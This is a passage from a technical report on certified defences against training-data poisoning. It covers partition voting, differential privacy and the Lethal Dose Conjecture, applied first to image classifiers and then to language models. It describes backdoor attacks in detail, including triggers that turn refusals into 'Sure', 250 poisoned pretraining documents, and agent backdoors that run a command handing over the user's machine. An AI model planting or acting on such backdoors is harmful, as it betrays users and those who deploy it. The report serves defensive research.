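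DP-SGD alone does not certify a model against changes to its input. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (May 2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, also add Gaussian noise to the input and calculate the combined effect. They describe each source of randomness by its privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. A privacy profile contains the same information as the hockey-stick divergences, with β = *e*^ε. Software written for privacy research can combine the profiles of many training steps and the input noise into one profile, which gives the certificate.

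They also apply the idea to DPA, by treating the vote as the answer of one base model picked at random. If an attacker has changed *R* of *N* partitions, the chance of picking an affected model is *R*/*N*. In all other cases, only the trigger matters. The combined profile is

*R*/*N* + (1 − *R*/*N*) × δ(trigger)

where δ(trigger) is the profile of the input noise. The launcher photograph's 36, 9 and 5 votes put the winner 54 percentage points ahead. Without a trigger, the formula gives the familiar certificate of 13. If the trigger can be up to half the size of the noise, δ(trigger) is 19.7% by total variation, and the certificate falls to 4. These four photographs can be anything the attacker likes, with any labels, and the engineer trains only 50 models. Each model does have to classify many noisy versions of every input. As in plain DPA, the certificate covers only half as many alterations.

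Saxena and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which must also be clean. Their DP-SGD certificates shrink as training goes on, because each pass over the data gives a poisoned sample another chance to influence the weights. They also found a mistake in an earlier published certificate for DP-SGD, which ignored that several poisoned samples can push an update further than one can. A buyer who accepts such a certificate is relying on a long mathematical argument and should have someone check it.

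### Small changes and free insertions

RAB and BagFlip, as well as Rose and Oprea's results against RAB, depend on each altered picture staying close to its original. On MNIST, a change of size 1 can mean turning one pixel from black to white or changing all 784 pixels by about 3.6% of the range. In tests without a trigger, when Rose and Oprea raised the limit to 2, the certificates were hardly better than those from plain bagging.

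Such limits suit an attacker who has to keep the changes invisible, perhaps because someone will look through the photographs, but not a broker who supplies the photographs. A photograph that the broker invented has no original to measure changes against, and Rose and Oprea's attacker can replace training samples but not insert or delete them. If the 28 photographs in the Gaussian example could have any content and any labels, the gap needed to certify an answer by total variation would rise from 44 to 79 percentage points.

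Even when the limit on the training data is acceptable, the limit on the trigger is a problem. An adversary who can tamper with the digital image might use a faint pattern, but one who has to mark a real vehicle needs a mark that a camera can detect from above. A panel that covers 20 by 20 pixels of a grayscale photograph and changes each pixel by half its range has a size of 10, twenty times the CIFAR-10 limit. BagFlip would count it as 400 altered features. Noise strong enough to hide the panel would probably hide the vehicle too.

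The plain vote certificate, computed for each photograph in use, is therefore the more useful of the two kinds when the supplier can insert any photographs into the training data and the adversary can paint any pattern. It holds for panels of any size and poisoned photographs of any content, as long as the number of poisoned photographs stays within the certified limit. The buyer then has to test separately whether panels and tarpaulins fool models trained on clean data.

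## How many poisoned samples can be certified

If an attacker can insert or delete any samples, the median number of poisoned samples that DPA can certify against ranges from 9 in 50,000 to 509 in 60,000 on the standard image datasets. If the attacker can only flip labels, the medians reach about 1% of the training set. Most of these figures date from 2020, and later methods have at best doubled or tripled them.

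### Published figures

The table gives median certified sizes, except in the bagging row. That row gives the share of test pictures, 91.1%, that were classified correctly and certified against 100 poisoned samples. Clean accuracy is accuracy without an attack. The value *k* is the number of pictures in each subsample for bagging and the number of partitions in the other rows.

| Method and year | Attacker may | Dataset | *k* | Clean accuracy | Certified size | Share of training set |
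|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, 2020 | insert or delete | MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| DPA, 2020 | insert or delete | MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| DPA, 2020 | insert or delete | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| DPA, 2020 | insert or delete | GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 0.051% |
| Bagging, 2020 | insert, delete or alter | MNIST | 100 | at least 91.1% | 100 | 0.17% |
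| SS-DPA, 2020 | flip labels | MNIST | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 | 1.1% |
| SS-DPA, 2020 | flip labels | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 0.78% |
| SS-DPA, 2020 | flip labels | GTSRB | 400 | 95.8% | 176 | 0.45% |
| Kernel regression vote, 2026 | flip labels | CIFAR-10 | 10 | n/a (correct pictures only) | 219 | 0.44% |

Levine and Feizi computed the DPA and SS-DPA figures, Jia and colleagues the bagging figure and Mohgaonkar and colleagues the 2026 figure.

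An altered picture counts as two changes in the DPA rows, so DPA's best medians cover 254 altered pictures on MNIST, 10 on GTSRB and 4 on CIFAR-10. Bagging's 100 already covers alterations, and this difference can change which method does better. *Run-Off Election* reports that Finite Aggregation certified 92.8% of MNIST test pictures against 100 insertions or deletions, compared with 91.1% for bagging. Against 100 alterations, which count as 200 changes, Finite Aggregation certified 87.9%, less than bagging.

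If an attacker targets a single class, the poisoned share of the whole training set can understate the poisoned share of that class. GTSRB has 43 classes with an average of about 900 pictures, so 20 poisoned pictures are roughly 2% of an average class. On CIFAR-10, nine poisoned pictures are less than 0.2% of a class.

All these figures assume the attacker can choose a different set of poisoned samples for each test input, up to the full budget each time. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) includes a DPA certificate that assumes a single poisoned set for all inputs, which can raise the guaranteed accuracy but never lower it.

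Newer work has not produced a much larger median. For arbitrary poison on CIFAR-10, the best result in *Run-Off Election* implies a median of at least 18, or 0.04% of the training set, if its unexplained jump in accuracy is real. The 2% that Rose and Oprea reached on handwritten 1s and 7s applies only to poison that makes small changes to each picture. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies the training run itself and describes its method as complementary to voting.

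Levine and Feizi certified a median of 392 flipped labels on CIFAR-10 in 2020, more than the 219 that Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified in 2026, even though the newer median leaves out misclassified pictures. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that their 10 partitions certify 26.5% more flips than an ordinary vote of 1,000 partitions, but that vote had a median of only 173. Levine and Feizi also used 1,000 partitions and the same pretrained features. The newer method does better at the extreme, where a single model kept some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips.

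### More partitions, weaker base models

Adding partitions raises DPA's ceiling of *k*/2 but leaves each base model with fewer training images. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 show when adding more partitions stops being worthwhile.

| Partitions | Pictures per base model | Ceiling | DPA clean accuracy | DPA median | SS-DPA clean accuracy | SS-DPA median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
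| 250 | 200 | 125 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

Increasing the number of partitions from 50 to 250 raises the maximum number of poisoned samples DPA can certify fivefold, but lowers the median because the base models disagree more. With 1,000 partitions, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test pictures, so there is no median certified number. The median drops more sharply for traffic signs, from 20 with 50 partitions to 4 with 100. With 100 partitions, each base model has only about nine pictures of each type of sign, and the vote's accuracy falls from 89% to 56%.

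SS-DPA is affected much less, because its base models share features. With 50 or 250 partitions, its median is at or just below the ceiling, so the number of partitions limits the certificate more than the accuracy of the base models does.

The best number of partitions also depends on how large an attack the buyer wants to defend against. On CIFAR-10, 50 partitions give a higher median than 250, but they cannot certify any picture against 40 poisoned samples. In the *Run-Off Election* tests, 250 partitions certified 19% of pictures against 40 poisoned samples.

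### A larger test on ImageNet

CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 50,000 training images. In 2023, Wang and Feizi tested DPA on ImageNet, a harder problem with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images, which were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The table shows how often the single network and the votes ranked the right class first, in their top five, and in their top 100.

| Partitions | Ceiling | One base model | Vote | Vote, first 5 | Vote, first 100 |
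|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single network) | 0 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 76.6% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 60.4% | 92.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 24.0% | 32.1% | 56.5% | 92.0% |
| 7 | 3 | 18.6% | 26.0% | 49.2% | 88.7% |
| 9 | 4 | 15.4% | 23.6% | 45.6% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 8 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 38.1% | 83.2% |

With 16 partitions, the classifier lost about two-thirds of its accuracy and could certify predictions against at most 8 poisoned pictures, or one in 160,000. Even with three partitions, it classified fewer than half of the test pictures correctly, so it had no median certified size. A contractor could not sell a classifier this inaccurate, even with certificates.

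Most of the loss comes from the smaller share of data. The base models were also narrower than the single network, but the difference in width had little effect. A network of the same width as those in the four-partition vote reached 50.7% when trained on all the pictures and 24.0% when trained on a quarter of them. Longer training might recover some of the loss, because every model made 20 passes over its data, so a model with a sixteenth of the pictures took about a sixteenth as many training steps.

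Accuracy fell less on easier versions of the task. When Wang and Feizi counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the top 100 predictions, accuracy with 16 partitions fell only from 97% to 83%. They take this as a sign that voting could suit coarse classification with large datasets. Sorting vehicles into four classes is a coarse task, but the training set will seldom have a million photographs.

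Wang and Feizi suggest a way to choose the number of partitions with little compute. The engineer trains single models on smaller and smaller fractions of the data until they are no longer accurate enough, then divides the size of the dataset by the smallest amount that was adequate. The result is the largest sensible number of partitions. The rule assumes that the vote is about as accurate as its base models, which was roughly true on ImageNet but can be too pessimistic. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, the base models had an average accuracy of 50%, but the vote was right 93% of the time.

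### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Even a defense that avoids this trade-off may face a limit that applies to all defenses. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs *n* clean samples to get an input right, no defense can tolerate more than on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned samples in a training set of *N*. At that level of poisoning, a random draw of *n* samples contains about one poisoned sample on average, so a learner can no longer count on seeing *n* clean ones.

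More formally, *n* is the smallest number of clean samples with which some learner gives the right answer for a particular input with at least a fixed probability. Under the conjecture, for every learner and every *N*, an attacker can reduce the chance of a right answer to that of a random guess by making at most *c* × *N*/*n* insertions and deletions on average, where *c* is an unspecified constant. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows how the clean data are distributed, and it excludes programs that ignore their training data, such as one that always answers "truck".

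Two theorems in the paper explain why the two quantities should be linked. Suppose a new vehicle appears in 0.1% of photographs, and a learner must learn from the labels whether it is a launcher or a truck. The two possible distributions of labeled photographs differ by 0.1% in total variation.

1. With *n* photographs, the chance that a learner answers "launcher" can differ between the two cases by at most *n* × 0.1%. A difference of 50 percentage points therefore takes at least 500 photographs.
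2. By changing 0.1% of the photographs on average, an attacker can make data from the launcher case look exactly like data from the truck case. In a set of 50,000, this means relabeling about 50 photographs.

After such an attack, the data would be the same in both cases, so no learner can be right in both. Here *N*/*n* is 100, and the attacker needs about 50 changes.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

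The general claim remains a conjecture. Wang and colleagues work it out for three simplified problems:

- **Naming clusters.** The learner can already sort inputs perfectly into *c* classes but does not know which label belongs to which class. It needs on the order of *c* clean samples, and poisoning a share of the data on the order of 1/*c* defeats any defense.
- **Memorizing.** There are *m* unrelated inputs, each with its own label, so an example of one input reveals nothing about another. The learner needs on the order of *m* samples, and the attacker needs a share on the order of 1/*m*.
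- **Bell-shaped clusters.** Each of *c* classes forms a round Gaussian cloud. The learner needs at least on the order of *c*/Δ samples, and the attacker needs at most a share on the order of Δ/*c*. The number Δ is small when the input lies almost equally far from the two nearest cloud centers.

In the first two problems, the two quantities match because a learner can wait for a labeled example of the right kind. For the Gaussian clouds, the result gives a minimum for *n*, and a full match also requires a learner that succeeds with about that many samples. The same difficulty prevents a general proof. A task might need many samples because there are many possible rules, even if no two are easy to confuse. An attacker might then need more than *N*/*n* changes.

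The cluster problem helps explain why SS-DPA's certificates are so large. When the features separate the classes, an attacker has to flip about half the labels in two classes to prevent the learner from matching those classes to their correct labels. With two equal classes, that is half of all labels. Levine and Feizi's special method for handwritten 1s and 7s certified nearly 46%, so it had little room for improvement. With ten equal classes, it is about 10% of all labels, far more than the 0.78% that SS-DPA certified on CIFAR-10. The limit on CIFAR-10 is probably lower than 10%, because the features do not separate its classes perfectly.

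Half of the argument about DPA is already proved. If the engineer makes *N*/*n* partitions, each base model gets *n* samples. If the winning class then leads by a fixed share of the votes, DPA's certificate is a fixed fraction of *N*/*n*. If the conjecture also holds, no other defense can beat DPA by more than a constant factor, provided that DPA uses the most efficient learner available. That constant might still be large enough to matter to a buyer.

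Wang and colleagues tested the advice that follows from this, to look for learners that need less data. They trained the base models on automatically altered versions of each picture, using sets of alterations called AutoAugment policies. On CIFAR-10, the base models then needed only half as much data for the same accuracy, so the engineer could use twice as many partitions, and the certificates roughly doubled. On traffic signs, the certificates more than tripled. The same gains would raise the medians in the first table to about 18 pictures on CIFAR-10 and 60 on GTSRB, still only 0.04% and 0.15% of the data.

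Augmentation may not account for all of the improvement, because the new base models also trained for three to five times as many passes, with smaller batches and a different learning rate. One of the two augmentation policies for CIFAR-10 came from a search on CIFAR-10 itself. Doing this with a supplier's data would break the proof, because all the partitions would share a policy computed from the training set. The other policy came from ImageNet and worked about as well.

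An apparent counterexample also fits the conjecture. On CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbor defense had tolerated far more poison than DPA, though its clean accuracy was low. It compared pictures by hand-designed features that describe the directions of edges. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA's base models the same features, DPA's certificates rose to a similar level. The advantage had come from a learner that needed less data, as the conjecture predicts.

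The conjecture concerns an attack on one known input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that averaging the limit over many inputs assumes a separate poisoned set for each. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to use one poisoned set against all of them. A low limit for one photograph therefore does not mean the same number of samples could ruin the whole classifier.

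### Small military datasets

If each base model needs *n* photographs, DPA can split a training set of *N* photographs into at most *N*/*n* partitions. Its certificate can then cover at most *N*/(2*n*) poisoned photographs, or 1/(2*n*) of the training set. The table shows this limit for two datasets.

| Photographs each base model needs | Largest share DPA can certify | In 2,000 photographs | In 50,000 photographs |
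|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% | 50 | 1,250 |
| 50 | 1% | 20 | 500 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 1 | 25 |

These ceilings are reached only when the vote is unanimous. In the DPA rows of the first table, the medians were between a third and four-fifths of the ceiling. A contractor with 2,000 photographs and base models that need 500 each could therefore expect a typical certificate to cover one or two inserted photographs, or at most one altered photograph.

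Collecting more photographs raises the number of poisoned samples that DPA can certify, but not their share of the training set. If a broker supplies a tenth of the photographs and might have poisoned all of them, DPA can help only if each base model can learn the task from five photographs. The Lethal Dose Conjecture suggests that other methods would face a similar limit, up to the unknown constant.

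Rare vehicles are harder to protect than these totals imply, because *n* counts all the photographs a learner must see, including those of other vehicles. If launchers make up 1% of the data and a learner needs 50 of them, *n* is about 5,000. A set of 10,000 photographs then allows only two partitions, even if the other vehicles are easy to learn. An attacker who knows that the set contains 20 pictures of a new launcher can delete them all, and no training method can recover the lost information. Similarly, Wang and colleagues note that handwritten 1s are usually easier to learn than 6s, 8s and 9s, so they should also be harder to poison.

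A contractor can reduce *n* by starting from a pretrained network, as Jia and colleagues did for bagging. This may be the only way to get useful certificates for a small dataset. However, the buyer then has to trust whoever pretrained the network.

### Certificates and observed attacks

Attackers in published experiments usually poison more samples than the certificates cover. *Abstract Gradient Training* cites work in which poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to cause targeted misclassifications. On CIFAR-10 that would be 500 images, over fifty times DPA's median certificate. An attack of this size may still fail against DPA's vote, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

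Wang and Feizi's backdoor attacks on ImageNet show what happens when the number of poisoned samples exceeds the certified limit. They tried both the 16-by-16-pixel black square and a single black pixel as triggers. The table shows how often each trigger made the model assign test images to the attacker's class. With 1,000 classes, chance alone would give a rate of about 0.1%.

| Poisoned pictures | Square, single network | Square, 16-model vote | One pixel, single network | One pixel, 16-model vote |
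|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 85.2% | 56.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Even the smallest attack used four times as many poisoned pictures as the ceiling of 8, so DPA could not have certified any answer against these attacks. Its vote still weakened the smaller attacks that used the square trigger, and it withstood the one-pixel trigger with 1,281 poisoned pictures, about 160 times the ceiling.

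Real attacks rarely match the worst case that the proof assumes, because some poisoned images share a partition and a base model may need several of them to learn the trigger.

Wang and Feizi call the last effect poisoning overfitting. Random partitioning gives each base model about the same percentage of poisoned samples as the full dataset but a much smaller number, and the vote adds protection only because the number matters too. With 32 poisoned pictures, each base model gets about two, often too few to learn the square from. With 128, each gets about eight, and most of the protection is gone. The one-pixel trigger is harder to learn, and even 80 examples per model were too few.

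A lower attack success rate also does not mean that the vote labeled more triggered pictures correctly, because Wang and Feizi counted only answers in the attacker's class. The 16-model vote was right on 18% of ordinary pictures, so most of the triggered pictures it kept out of the attacker's class probably got some other wrong label. The vote might therefore be a bad choice for a buyer even under attack.

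The extra protection might not hold against a different attack. Wang and Feizi chose the poisoned pictures at random and did not adapt the trigger to the vote. They suggest that researchers try to design attacks that avoid poisoning overfitting. An attacker who found a trigger that networks learn from one or two examples could remove most of the gap between the certificate and the observed robustness.

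For flipped labels, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could calculate the gap. It was large with 10 partitions of CIFAR-10, but with 1,000 partitions their median matched the median from counting votes. Each base model then had only about 50 labels, and flipping one could be enough to change its vote. An attacker who knew which labels to flip would then have needed hardly any more flips than the certificate covered.

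## Certificates for language models

A contractor that supplies a language model usually starts with one that another organization has pretrained on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. The contractor then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task. An attacker can poison either the pretraining text or the fine-tuning examples. The certificates in this section cover only the fine-tuning examples, and researchers have computed them only for small models.

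### Voting one token at a time

The contractor might also supply an assistant that answers analysts' written questions about the vehicle photographs. DPA certifies an answer by counting votes for each class, but written answers don't come from a short list of classes. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. If 50 base models each wrote a full answer, they might all identify a rocket launcher but word it in 50 different ways, so each answer would get one vote and there would be no margin to certify.

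The models can instead vote on each token. Every model proposes a first token, the token with the most votes goes into the answer, and every model then proposes a token to follow it. Each vote is a classification with 50,000 classes, one for each possible token, so the ordinary vote certificate applies to it.

The certificate for a whole passage is the smallest of its token certificates. If the attacker poisons no more samples than that, they cannot change the first token, so the models choose the second token after the same text as before. The attacker cannot change that token either, and the same reasoning applies to every later token. A single close vote, perhaps between "the" and "a", can therefore reduce the certificate for the whole passage to zero.

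### Stability and validity

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, a paper from February 2026, distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that no attack within the budget can change the output. Validity means that no such attack can make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase. Validity allows harmless changes of wording, so its certificates can be much larger.

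Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), the paper's method, finds the smallest number of poisoned samples that could force the model to output a chosen token. The attacker's best strategy is to move votes from the leading token to the target. Once the leader ties with the second token, the attacker takes votes from both, then from the top three, and so on until the target wins.

Suppose a user makes a request that the assistant should refuse, and 20 base models vote on the first token of the reply. "I" and "Sorry" would both begin a refusal, and the attacker wants the vote to produce "Sure".

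| Votes moved to "Sure" | "I" | "Sorry" | "As" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

If "Sure" loses ties, the attacker needs six poisoned samples, so the validity certificate is five. The stability certificate is zero, because one changed vote is enough to replace "I" with "Sorry".

To certify against a harmful phrase, the engineer repeats the calculation for each token, assuming that the model has already produced the phrase's earlier tokens. The paper takes the smallest result, which is cautious because an attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win the vote for every token.

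Each certificate covers only a harmful phrase chosen in advance, so a certificate against "the vehicle is a truck" does not cover "this looks like a lorry". The method therefore suits outputs with a fixed form, such as commands, better than free prose. The first token is also a useful target because, according to the paper, many attacks on a model's safety training work by replacing an opening such as "Sorry" with "Sure".

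Token voting is slow because no model can continue until all of them have voted on the current token. To reduce the delay, the models can vote on phrases of several tokens. In the paper, five-token phrases gave similar validity guarantees with about a fifth of the computation. With much longer phrases, the votes again scatter over different wordings.

### Choosing a tool

The paper's largest certificates are for an agent, a language model that acts by calling external software tools. The training data were 50,000 examples, each pairing a request with the right tool, drawn from the Toucan dataset and limited to 150 tools. The engineers split the examples into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, on each partition. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and LoRA,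 which trains small additions to the network and leaves its original weights unchanged.

| Models | Right tool | Median certified size | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without fine-tuning | 40% | n/a | n/a |
| 500 models, LoRA in all layers | 67% | 249 | 0.50% |
| 500 models, LoRA in the last 3 layers | 54% | 163 | 0.33% |

The median of 249 is close to the maximum of 250, so on at least half of the test requests, nearly all 500 models agreed. Every tool except the chosen one counted as harmful, so validity was almost the same as stability, and the task was ordinary classification with 150 classes.

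The certificates cover wrong choices too. At least half of the requests had a certificate of 249 or more, and the agent picked the wrong tool for about a third of all requests. The share of requests with both the right tool and a certificate of 249 or more could therefore be from 17% to 67%.

Part of the agreement must come from the shared base model. If fine-tuning changed nothing, all 500 models would give identical answers, with 40% accuracy and the maximum certificate for every answer. Training only the last three layers reduced both the accuracy and the certificates, although it might be expected to change the models less and so keep them more alike. Perhaps models that learn the task badly make more varied mistakes.

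Training only the last layers saves time when the models are used. One graphics card took 0.3 seconds to answer a request with a single model and 150 seconds with all 500 in turn. Running all 500 was about six times as fast with the last-layer version, presumably because the first 13 layers are identical in every model and need to run only once. According to the paper, training and deploying the 500 models takes under two hours on one card.

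### Preference training

The second set of experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the other. Developers use it to teach models to refuse harmful requests, among other things. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. With 20 partitions, no certificate could cover more than 10 poisoned samples. The table gives the share of first tokens certified against nine.

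| Base model | Stability, plain vote | Stability, run-off vote | Validity, TPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% |

The run-off beat TPA even though stability is the stricter guarantee, because an opening that cannot change also cannot become "Sure". The two columns come from different ways of counting votes and slightly different settings for how randomly the models chose their tokens. An engineer might get a better result by calculating validity for a run-off.

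Longer passages were harder to certify. The plain vote guaranteed an unchanged opening of about six tokens on average against one poisoned sample and less than one token against nine. TPA could rule out the continuation of a harmful answer for 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned sample and for 8 or 9 tokens against nine.

Supervised fine-tuning gave better certificates than DPO, relative to the maximum possible. The median certificate for tool choice after supervised fine-tuning was 249 out of 250, while the median for an unchanged first token after DPO was between 3 and 8 out of 10, depending on the model. The training method may not explain this gap, because the DPO experiments also used different models, a twenty-fifth as many partitions and a different task with far more possible outputs.

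The paper also extends TPA to conversations, where one poisoned training set must make the model give a harmful answer and maintain it after the user replies "Are you sure?" As in Chen and colleagues' collective certificate for bagging, an integer program searches for the single attack that succeeds on the most prompts. For batches of 100 prompts, the share of first tokens certified against nine poisoned samples rose from 26–55% to 93–99%.

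Those last figures need checking. As printed, the program lets the attacker use only the base models that already vote for the harmful token, but according to the proof, the attacker cannot use those models. The theorem also gives the largest share of prompts that an attack can change as the share that survives. Both may be misprints, but the large improvement for validity is still surprising, because the corresponding program for stability changed the results at nine poisoned samples by less than one percentage point.

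In a test with a real attack, the vote gave much more protection than its certificates guaranteed. The attacker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" made the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. For OLMo-1B, the attack's success rate on Tesla was 48.9% with a single model and 5.7% with the vote. Some of this difference may arise because each of the 20 voting models trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and so had less opportunity to learn the backdoor.

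### The 250-document attack

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents a pretraining attack needs. The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, and also trained separate models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

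Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. Even a rise of 50 means the text is visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested.

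The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs therefore does not grow with the dataset, at least for this backdoor and these model sizes.

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed did depend on the training settings. In the 1,000-example dataset, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) to a sixteenth of its original value. They note that fine-tuning data often come from external contractors,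 whom an adversary might infiltrate.

The study tested a simple behavior, writing gibberish. Anthropic, which ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns against concluding that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

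The study also did not show that the backdoors would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Further clean training weakened the language-switching backdoor, and a simulated alignment stage almost eliminated it in one model. However, that stage trained the model to answer German questions in English, which is nearly the opposite of the backdoor. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted could not target the training so precisely.

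### Later attacks on pretraining data

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. A trigger made the agent run a command that gave the attacker control of the user's machine. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and ordinary tests of ability did not reveal it.

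This attack took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the data, far more than the gibberish attack did. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests. That attack is weak, but it may be enough for an adversary who needs to get into one machine.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable at every stage of training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoned data to make models favor one company over another, and found that larger models kept less of this preference after instruction tuning. Model size may affect a preference between two companies differently from a command tied to a trigger.

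Graf and colleagues also estimated that about 0.13% of attempts to post a poisoned comment on a random web page would reach a training set. The rest would fail because the page has no comment section, or because text extraction or quality filters remove the comment. An attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages through, which automated posting could manage. However, the comments in their study averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not have the same effect.

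### The attacks set against the certificates

The median tool-calling certificate of 249 counts fine-tuning examples, so the 50 to 90 fine-tuning examples that changed GPT-3.5-turbo are a better comparison than the 250-document attack, which used pretraining documents. A certificate of 249 is large enough to cover 90 inserted examples. If an altered example counts as two changes, as in DPA, the certificate covers 124 alterations, which is still enough. The preference-training certificates, which are at most 10, are far too small.

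So for a task like choosing a tool, certificates can cover more poisoned samples than a demonstrated attack needed, which was not true for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. As with photographs, the buyer still has to compute a certificate for each request the agent receives. The February 2026 paper lists triggered backdoors among the threats its method does not resolve.

If planting a backdoor takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, voting would also be more effective than its certificates indicate, as it was against the smaller black-square attacks on ImageNet. Suppose ten models pretrained on separate data vote on each token, and each model needs more than 100 poisoned documents to learn a backdoor. The certificate could cover at most five documents, but an attacker who has to control at least five of the models would need more than 500. Even then, a backdoor that makes models output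 gibberish would be a poor choice, because the backdoored models would spread their votes over random tokens.

Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get one web page into the training data could make the page longer. The page would still count as one sample in a partition vote, but only if the engineer assigns whole pages to partitions before cutting the pages into pieces for training.

### Why no one certifies pretraining

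A DPA certificate against 250 pretraining documents requires at least 500 separately pretrained models, all in agreement. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document study was trained on 260 billion tokens, so splitting that text among 500 models would give each one 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters. A model that small could hardly write a coherent answer, and it is even less likely that all 500 would agree.

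A larger collection of training data supports only a proportionally larger model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented family of language models, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase. A five-hundredth of that data, or 11 billion tokens, would support a model with about 550 million parameters.

Pretraining 500 full-size models would cost about $1 billion. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the pretraining of that 32-billion-parameter model at about 1.05 million hours of graphics-card time, or $2.1 million at the $2 an hour that *Olmo 3* assumes. Each model would also need its own 5.5 trillion tokens, and generating each token of an answer would require running all 500 models. Three full-size models would be affordable, but they could certify against only one poisoned document.

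Differential privacy limits the influence of each document without dividing the data. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model pretrained entirely with differential privacy, though it is less capable than comparable models trained without it. Its privacy guarantee does not give a useful poisoning certificate. In the earlier example, ε = 0.1 gave a certificate of nine. To cover 250 documents, the engineer would need an ε below about 0.004 and would have to repeat the whole pretraining many times.

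Certificates for language models treat the pretrained model as fixed and cover only changes to the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* warns of the same gap in privacy protection, where securing only the fine-tuning stage can create "a false sense of security" because the pretraining data remain exposed.

A backdoor in the base model can make a wrong answer look especially safe. All 500 fine-tuned copies start with the backdoor, and experiments by Hu and colleagues show that clean fine-tuning may not remove it. When a request contains the trigger, all 500 could choose the attacker's tool, and the vote would give that choice the largest possible certificate.

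## Which contractor arrangements the certificates cover

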